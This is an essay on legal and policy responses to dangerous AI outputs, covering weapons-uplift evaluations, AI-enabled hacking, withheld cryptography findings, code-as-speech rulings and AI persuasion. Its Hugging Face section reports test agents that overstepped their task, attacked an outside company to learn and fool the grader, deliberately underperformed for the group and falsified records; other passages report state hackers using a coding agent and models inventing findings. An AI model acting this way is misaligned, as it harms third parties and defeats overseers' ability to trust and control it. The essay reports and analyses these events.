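Expert judgement avoids some of these problems, but it is noisy. Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (insights few experts in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved them meaningful time. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4. These ratings also measure how much the model helps an expert, which may differ from how much it helps an undergraduate.

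### How Anthropic rates its own models

Anthropic combines exams, trials and expert ratings to decide whether a model has reached either of two thresholds. The lower one, CB-1, concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it with catastrophic results. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

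Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, puts the model at the lower threshold but not the higher one. Anthropic says nobody can tell with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1, a model of similar ability, reaches the lower threshold, so the company treats it as though it does and adds protections. OpenAI reasoned in the same way about its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, noted that several companies had added safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. These ratings show that developers are worried and no longer reassured by their tests, but they don't show that a model's help would be enough for a science graduate to build a weapon.

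It has become harder to judge whether models reach the higher threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, from June, called this a "much less clear judgment" and acknowledged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, records a change to the threshold. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did not reach it. The model rarely had new ideas, gave over-optimistic plans and presented guesses as firm figures, and some of its mistakes took expertise to catch.

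Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on difficult scientific scenarios, one of them involving viruses that infect bacteria. In that scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in the time without the model. Graders estimated that people without it would need 15 working days to reproduce the work, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model apparently saves trained people a lot of time without making their plans very practical.

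Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't reach the higher threshold, but doubts that this way of testing would give warning of a sudden jump in ability, and asks what result would have counted as reaching the threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, also points out that Anthropic depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. A company can reasonably use judgement to decide when to be careful, but a legislature that wanted to ban the release of models above some level of danger would need a clearer line or have to let a regulator make the same sort of judgement.

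Anthropic's safeguards already include something like the buffer zone that Salib wants the law to have. Since Claude Fable 5, its strongest publicly available models have had filters that restrict a wide range of biology questions with both peaceful and harmful uses. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has the strong filters, and organisations doing biomedical research or security work can apply for Mythos. The computer scientist John Thickstun is uncomfortable with leaving such decisions to companies. Interviewed for the Associated Press in Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), he describes firms making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

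### What people have asked Claude for

Exams and trials can't show whether anyone is trying to misuse a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological research that worried the company. All involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not allege that any of them meant harm. People doing this kind of research may not know what their employers intend. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought their work was basic or defensive.

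In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a service that gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and rerouted biology requests to other companies' more permissive models.

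In another case, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the filters limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. Two further cases concerned toxins and venoms. Anthropic had designed the filter to stop novices from obtaining known weapons, so it let through most of this work, which was expert research on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that no filter can reliably detect intent in such work, and that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biological capabilities.

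Anthropic doesn't treat any of this as a sign of an imminent attack. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can't check these accounts, because the company withheld the names of the institutions, countries and techniques. If they are accurate, the chikungunya case weakens the argument for leaving refusals to each company's discretion, since when one company refused, the users went to another. A law binding every developer would help, but it would be hard to apply to foreign companies or to models whose weights people have already downloaded.

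### Is information really what attackers lack?

Sceptics think that what would-be attackers lack is mostly practical skill, not information. Much of the relevant science has been in print for decades, and few people have managed to use it. The best-known example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had money, laboratories and trained scientists. Its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. Its nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and seriously injured about 50. That would meet SB 53's casualty threshold, but such an agent could do far more harm in more skilled hands. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared the cult with several national programmes and argued that success depended on experienced people working together for years, which neither money nor published papers could replace.

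One reply is that a competent adviser might have noticed some of the mistakes a group like Aum made, and models do well on troubleshooting exams. The British result also suggests that public information doesn't make a model redundant, because the comparison group had the whole internet and still wrote feasible plans much less often than those with a model. This reply is weaker against Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, because a model that gives good advice to one person still isn't an experienced team. Anthropic's own reviewers also keep finding that its models have poor judgement about long projects.

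Sceptics also argue that attackers would struggle to get the materials. This argument is strong for chemical weapons, since an attacker needs a substantial quantity of the agent and governments control many of the ingredients. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a pathogen multiplies and a small amount can be enough. Companies that make DNA to order are an important safeguard against biological weapons, since they can check requests against lists of dangerous sequences. Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA that would get past such checks and still work. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and Anthropic doubts that the scoring reliably shows whether the designs would work. Better checks by suppliers therefore seem worthwhile whatever happens to models, but it would be unwise to assume that they will always work.

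Models from 2025 probably gave beginners a modest amount of practical help. Current models probably give more, but it's hard to tell how much more from exams and expert ratings alone. People who already have some training seem to gain the most. In court, a government defending a restriction could cite the British study and the developers' own precautions as evidence that the danger is more than conjecture. Its opponents would cite the laboratory trial, and could fairly add that a ban aimed at novices does little about the trained people who benefit more.

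### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large, expensive plants that are difficult to hide, and governments guard the existing stocks. Knowledge has long been the smaller obstacle. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and within about three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. A terrorist group without these materials would therefore gain very little from a model that explained bomb design perfectly.

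Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, need less rare ingredients, but would probably kill far fewer people.

A government that already has the material, or the plants to make it, could use a model for the ordinary engineering around a weapon, including the missile that carries it. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, including one with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. As far as anyone knows, the group had no nuclear material. Its one test flight, of a smaller guided rocket, appears to have failed, and its members asked Claude why within hours.

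## Attack code and outputs that act without a human

The group in Yemen still needed a rocket, but an attack on a computer network may need only software, which a language model can write and, when it works as an agent, also run. The code can do damage without anyone reading or believing it. The attacker also avoids the obstacles that stop most would-be poisoners, such as scarce ingredients and a lack of laboratory skill.

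Malicious code was doing serious damage before language models could write it. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread by itself from Ukraine to companies around the world and wiped their computers. The White House estimated the cost at $10 billion. A similar attack by an unsupervised model could exceed SB 53's billion-dollar threshold, although much of NotPetya's cost was lost business, which may not count as property damage. Most attacks are far smaller, and victims with good backups can often restore their systems, so the harm is usually easier to reverse than that of an epidemic.

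### From test websites to real targets

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (February 2024), Fang and colleagues connected language models to a web browser and had them try to exploit 15 security flaws in test websites on their own. Given five attempts at each flaw, an agent running on GPT-4 exploited 11 without knowing in advance what the flaw was, while GPT-3.5 exploited one.

Two months later the same group tested whether language models could exploit 15 publicly disclosed flaws in real software. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 succeeded 87 percent of the time when given the public description of a flaw and 7 percent of the time without it. The other nine models and standard scanning programs exploited none of the flaws. So the best model of early 2024 could turn a published description into an attack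 but could rarely find a serious flaw by itself.

That limit didn't last. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report of December 2025 found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. It also described the first model to complete tasks that normally require more than ten years of human experience. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws autonomously when the company launched it in April 2026.

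In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined that level, roughly, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

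More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on targets such as hospitals and water treatment plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in alarming people. But intelligence officials, who don't have that interest, had given the same timescale in a joint statement that summer, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

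Showing that models can hack is easier than showing how much more damage hackers will do with them. Tests often leave out the defenders who would notice an intrusion and respond. Defenders can also use the same models to find flaws first, and a flaw that has been fixed everywhere is useless to an attacker. This should help large software companies, which can issue fixes quickly. It helps a small water utility much less, because the utility may take months to install a fix, and attackers can study the fix in the meantime to find the flaw.

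In November 2025, Anthropic reported the best-known case of criminal or hostile use. It said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had got into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each campaign. The model also made things up, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret it had discovered. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to check the account.

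If the account is right, a few people can now run an operation that used to need a team. But people approved the main steps, so a destructive campaign of this kind could fall into SB 53's gap for attacks with human oversight.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

No human approved the attack that OpenAI's agents made in July 2026. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into practice software through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on July 8 one of them started leaving messages for the others in an internal system they all used.

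METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

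METR worked out the motive from the agents' written reasoning. Within hours, the agents had found how to produce the right answer to any task in the test. But they expected the marking program to read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that hadn't found the answer in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked so that they could fool it. METR believes OpenAI had never set up such a check, in which case the agents' existing answers would have passed.

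Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it would help the others. Some deliberately ruined their own chances in the test to gather information for the group. To mislead the marking program, agents also falsified entries in about 7 percent of the records METR examined, though all the falsified entries METR found were small trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

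The agents ran their own programs on Hugging Face's servers and moved further into its systems before Hugging Face cut them off on July 13. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not include assessing the damage, so its findings don't cover what the agents took or what the repairs cost. The known harm is unauthorised access, with no reported deaths or physical destruction. On that evidence, the incident falls far short of SB 53's thresholds.

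METR's account has other limits. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI and a huge amount of text to read, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says it notes any omission that is important to its conclusions. But the main findings rest on about 1,300 records of agents at work, which makes them much stronger evidence than a company's press release.

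The incident also shows a limit of restricting what models tell the public. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI had not released, while GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Greenblatt, accounted for roughly 5 percent. A ban on offering the public a model that writes attack code would not have stopped agents from attacking another company from inside OpenAI's own test.

### Harm that nobody intended

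Some researchers share Salib's fear that a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe that no human intended. The system that turned a red block upside down to earn its reward did no damage because it controlled only blocks. But passwords, computing power and freedom from interruption help with almost any goal, so a more capable system may try to get them even when its goal is trivial. If that system runs or can break into something important, people could be hurt as a side effect.

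The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for most of this argument. Hundreds of agents took passwords and attacked a company they had no quarrel with, for a test score. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, calls it "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

The conditions were unusual. OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, had given some of them impossible tasks, and was testing them without the safeguards it puts on its products. The agents also stopped well short of anything catastrophic. These facts make it hard to infer how often an ordinary product would behave like this, but they are less reassuring about how severe the harm could be. The same persistence directed at a hospital's computers could kill patients, even if the agents had no intent to hurt anyone.

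An attack like this is awkward for the law because liability often depends on what somebody was thinking. The main federal hacking statute requires a person to have acted intentionally or knowingly. The requirement of a guilty mind is especially strong in speech law. Someone who urges a crowd to riot is guilty of incitement only if they meant to cause lawbreaking, and since 2023 the Supreme Court has required prosecutors in threat cases to show that the speaker was at least reckless about how others would take the words. These requirements protect people who speak carelessly or are misunderstood, and they keep everyone else from staying silent out of fear.

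Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI did not know that they were doing it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). No customer was involved. The agents' written reasoning looks a lot like a guilty mind, but the law doesn't treat a program as a person who can have one. Nobody could therefore be punished for this attack under a statute that covered only intentional attacks.

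The obvious alternative is to hold people responsible for failing to take precautions, as the law does with careless drivers and doctors. California is attempting something like this. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. He asked a judge to declare the company's practices a public nuisance, order changes and make it give up the profits. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little oversight. The state therefore alleges that OpenAI knew about the danger, but not that it knew about the attack.

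Bonta also alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the agents got into other systems, including foreign government databases of health information. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that since July it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The first point has some support, since METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But that point is a poor defence, because a precaution can be reasonable even if a whole industry neglects it.

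The nuisance claim concerns how OpenAI ran its tests and would be the same whatever the agents' messages contained, so OpenAI would have trouble presenting it as censorship. Bonta's other main claim is that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. That claim does concern the company's own speech, but the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial statements.

Dropping the guilty-mind requirement would be much riskier for answers that people read than for actions that AI agents take. A company that had to pay whenever a reader misused an explanation, however careful it had been, would refuse to explain a lot of chemistry and computer science. Making a company pay for poor precautions when its agents break into a server discourages break-ins and has little effect on what anyone can learn.

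### Findings that the companies kept secret

Models can also find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects computers. Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, and lets a computer check that a message or software update came from its supposed sender. Banks, phones and websites depend on it.

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. The other worked on a deliberately reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so publishing them put nobody at much risk, and it helped other researchers.

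On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government promptly, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards that the government designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now intend to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

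Withholding the details also gives everyone else time to migrate. But outsiders must then rely on the companies' account of how serious the problem is, and an organisation deciding whether to pay for an urgent replacement can't check which of its systems are at risk. The details may not stay secret for long, because two companies found weaknesses independently and others have capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

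The First Amendment doesn't prevent a company from keeping its own research private. It would be different if officials had ordered the companies to stay silent or threatened them into it. The statement describes "close consultation on what to disclose and when", which suggests cooperation, and it doesn't mention any order.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping customers develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This is in tension with the companies' defence of their own work, which is that people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive repeated attempts to break them. Most of the people who make such attempts work at universities and other companies. Safeguards that stop criminals from attacking a cipher will probably also stop these researchers from testing it, unless they can get special access.

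### When courts treat code as speech

If Congress made such safeguards law, companies would probably argue that computer code is speech. Judges have argued about this since the 1990s, and Judge Krause (2026) reviewed the main decisions for a federal appeals court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*.

The argument began with encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government's export rules required a licence. In 1999 an appeals court sided with him. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. In the court's view, the code was still expression even though it could also encrypt messages. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before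 the rehearing. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other judges still cite it.

A second appeals court went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which concerned a professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, and it compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read either. The court thought that what the code did mattered only when deciding how strictly to test the law, and it chose intermediate scrutiny.

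Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, thinks *Junger*'s reasoning would count too much as speech, and quotes an objection by the law professor Orin Kerr. Kerr points out that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand somebody the lock and let them take it apart. By *Junger*'s reasoning, the padlock would then express ideas about padlocks, and robbing a bank would express how to rob one. Almost any object or act conveys information about itself, so conveying such information can't be enough to make something speech. Krause rejects the musical comparison on related grounds, because a score can't carry out a task merely by being written.

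The most useful decision for thinking about agents is *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000). A company sold a program that issued instructions to buy and sell currency contracts, and told customers to follow them without using their own judgement. The court held that these instructions were not protected speech. Although they were in English and people read them, they were designed to bypass the reader's mind, and the customer acted almost as a part of the machine.

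The same court built on this a year later in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a case about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. As Krause explains the decision, a programmer's commands to a computer are never protected, code addressed to an ordinary user may or may not be, and code addressed to another programmer generally is, because that programmer can understand it. The court still applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban on distributing the DVD program, because the ban was aimed at what the program did. It also said that a brief human action, such as clicking a mouse to start a program, doesn't turn the program's function into speech.

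Krause's own case involved Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed gun manufacturer. The company argued that the First Amendment protects all code. The court unanimously disagreed, and held that the amendment doesn't apply to "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. Anyone who wants its protection must first show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. To decide whether it does, judges should consider the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, how they use the code, its purpose and what it conveys.

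Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained what its files were or what ideas they expressed, even after the trial judge offered it a chance to do so. The court therefore never decided whether files for printing guns are speech. But it remarked that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, don't automatically violate the freedom of speech of the people who write such programs.

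The decision partly helps both sides. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the decision improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code, since the court agreed that some code qualifies. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal article, calls the decision "a new obstacle" as well as a new test. The obstacle probably matters more for attack code, which is usually written to make a computer do something.

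The ruling also binds federal courts in Delaware, where gun owners challenged a similar law in *Rigby v. Jennings*. A judge there blocked parts of that law in 2022, but based on the right to bear arms. Elsewhere the question is open. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) say in their petition to the Supreme Court that the appeals courts now disagree, and ask whether code that communicates something is covered "without more". New Jersey declined to respond until the Court asked it to, then filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). At the start of December the Court had not said whether it would take the case.

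### A student, an agent and a security report

These decisions suggest a rough line between expressing and doing. An output expresses something if it has its effect through a person's understanding, and does something if it has its effect when a machine runs it or a person obeys it as mechanically as the traders in *Vartuli* were supposed to. Rozenshtein describes a spectrum with no clear dividing line, and puts model weights near the functional end because even an expert can't read them. In all the cases, a human had written the code and wanted to share it, so a court would also have to decide whether code written by a model is anybody's speech.

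Suppose a student on a security course asks a model how a famous computer virus worked, and the model prints part of the program with a comment on each line. Under Krause's considerations this output looks expressive, because people can read the code and its purpose is to teach. But if the model prints the complete program, the student could also copy and run it. *Corley* suggests that a government could restrict the complete program because of what it does, as long as people remain free to discuss how it works. Such a rule would still block some precise explanations because, as Bernstein argued, a working program is sometimes the only precise way to explain an idea.

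Now suppose an agent writes the same program and runs it against a hospital. Nobody reads the code or learns from it, so a law against the attack restricts no one's expression. Having an employee click "approve" first would make little difference under *Corley*. But an agent's actions can still be speech. If a campaign group tells its agent to publish an article criticising the mayor, the agent sends commands to a web server, yet a law against publishing the article would plainly restrict speech. The difference is whether the government objects to the effect on the computer or to the message that people will read.

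A security report is the most difficult of the three. Suppose a model finds a flaw in the software that controls a city's water pumps and writes two pages explaining it. The manufacturer needs those pages to fix the flaw, and an attacker could use them until it does. The report can't do anything to a pump by itself, so it counts as expression, like a textbook. Yet it might be far more dangerous than a working program that attacks software nobody uses any more. The same is true of the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret, which are facts about mathematics. The line between expressing and doing depends on how an output causes harm, not on how much harm it causes.

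In such cases, security researchers customarily tell the manufacturer privately, give it a fixed period to issue a repair, often 90 days, and then publish. A law could require the same of AI companies. Such a law would be a prior restraint on true information, though a short, definite delay would be easier to defend than a permanent ban, especially if the company could still warn everyone who had to install the repair. The custom works poorly for a weakness in cryptography, because thousands of organisations have to replace their systems and no single manufacturer can do it for them. Officials would then decide for years what researchers could say, and some of them work for intelligence agencies that use unrepaired flaws to spy on other countries.

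## Deception, mass persuasion and discrimination

A nerve agent recipe or an attack on a city's water pumps could cause a disaster in a single event. Salib also wants governments to be able to restrict outputs that do little harm individually but could do great harm when there are millions of them. Examples are propaganda from automated accounts that pass for human, mass deception, and biased decisions by systems that run large institutions. The most extreme example is the Chinese government automating its oppression of the Uyghurs, from surveillance to enforcement.

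People already use AI for simpler deceptions. In 2024 fraudsters took about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. The same year, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary, which Biden won.

### How persuasive models are

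*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants had text conversations with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them to agree with a position on a political issue. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. A conversation raised average agreement by 9.4 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 percent of the change.

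Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common fear about AI propaganda, added less than half a point to the persuasive effect. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Another method used a second model to choose, from a dozen or more possible replies, the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 to 9 points, enough to match a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A law that covered only frontier models would therefore miss some very persuasive ones.

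The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and rated 81 percent of them accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

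Models seem to persuade by making many claims, and to become less accurate as they make more. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. If so, a law against false outputs would leave models with most of their persuasive power.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then tested models against people with a strong incentive to win, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further. They were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

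The models' advantage disappeared when the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as a person, and a model then did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The debaters averaged 54 words a reply and took about a minute and a half, while an unrestricted model sent 294 words almost at once. This result suggests that models win by supplying more information in the time available, and makes it less likely that they have a special power of manipulation.

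### From an experiment to an election

The researchers paid their participants, and most voters wouldn't choose to spend ten minutes discussing tax policy with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues think this reluctance may be the most important limit on AI persuasion. Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves each person it talks to by 10 points, 4 of those points last until election day, and one voter in fifty completes a conversation. Average opinion across the electorate then moves by 0.08 points.

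Evidence from real elections is also mixed. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that supported one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, which is a large shift for a presidential race. But in 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments and estimated that ordinary campaign contact and advertising persuade almost nobody in American general elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found no sign that AI disinformation had changed the 2024 presidential result, though they lacked the data to rule it out.

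Coordinated AI accounts might get around the problem of reaching voters, because people would encounter them in ordinary online discussions. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warn that many AI-run personas could work together to make a fringe opinion look like a consensus. Their article is mostly a forecast. OpenAI's agents coordinated in large numbers in July, but nobody has shown that voters would believe such personas.

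### When small harms add up

The American state laws count only harm from "a single incident", so a slow accumulation of small harms probably never qualifies as a catastrophe, however large the total.

Philosophers disagree about when small harms add up to a large one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no number of small annoyances to different people outweighs one person's agony. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases their victims' pain by too little to notice. Together they cause agony, and Parfit concludes that each acts wrongly.

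The viewers' annoyance is spread across millions of people, whereas the torturers' small contributions add up in the same victims. Spam is like the interrupted match, but propaganda is more like the torturers' buttons, because messages to millions of voters all affect one election. In 2000, a margin of 537 votes in Florida decided the US presidency, so a shift too small for any pollster to detect can change who governs. Fraud could be like either, depending on how much each victim loses. A million people will mostly be fine if they each lose $20, but not if they each lose their savings.

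Many small harms can add up to a catastrophe, but that doesn't mean the law should give their severity the same weight as that of an epidemic. Governments have to act early against a dangerous virus partly because its spread is irreversible. A wave of fraud builds over months, which gives banks, police and legislators time to see what is happening and respond based on evidence.

Self-government may be an exception. Voters normally correct a mistake at the next election. But if a faction wins power through mass deception and then takes control of the courts, the press and the counting of votes, voters may not get another fair election. The loss of self-government could be as permanent as the deaths that count under the state laws, and it could affect everyone in the country.

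The same reasoning counts against government control. The First Amendment gives political argument its strongest protection because officials have an interest in suppressing it. Enforcing a nerve agent ban too broadly deprives some chemists of information, but an official who decides which political messages are too persuasive can silence the people trying to vote that official out, and may entrench a government as permanently as the propaganda would. Nobody has shown that AI propaganda changes elections, while governments have often censored their critics, so for now the objection seems stronger than the argument for control, at least against rules that require officials to judge a message's merits.

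An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University proposes a rule based on how much a human contributed to the speech, so that officials would not have to decide whether it was true. A journalist who uses AI to tighten an article would keep full protection. A campaign worker who tells a swarm of agents to win votes, and has no part in writing the thousands of messages they post, would not count as the speaker. But the worker did choose which candidate to promote, and a court might well think that choice deserves protection.

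### Why the law protects some false statements

A government could avoid judging persuasiveness by restricting only false outputs. Laws against fraud and defamation have restricted some false statements for centuries, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly ruled that others are protected.

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama city official sued over a newspaper advertisement that supported the civil rights movement and got several facts wrong. The Supreme Court held that public officials can win a defamation case about their official conduct only by proving that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Otherwise people would keep quiet about true things they couldn't prove, which lawyers call a chilling effect. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a lawyer sued a magazine that had falsely called him a Communist. The Court remarked that false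 statements of fact have no constitutional value, but still required private individuals like him to prove that the speaker was at least careless.

In the third case, *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a member of a California water board named Xavier Alvarez was prosecuted under a federal law that made it a crime to falsely claim to have won the Medal of Honor. The Court struck the law down. Four of the six justices in the majority thought the government could have published a list of medal winners and let other people expose the liars. Governments can still punish lies that do specific harm, such as fraud and perjury. In 2018 the Court said it did not doubt that states could ban messages meant to mislead voters about how to vote. Such a ban would cover the New Hampshire calls.

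Rules that depend on a speaker's state of mind work as poorly for chatbots as they do for OpenAI's agents. If a model invents a bribery accusation against a senator, the company that runs the model has usually never seen the answer, so it didn't know the accusation was false or ignore a specific reason to doubt it. The senator would therefore probably lose a defamation suit under *Sullivan*.

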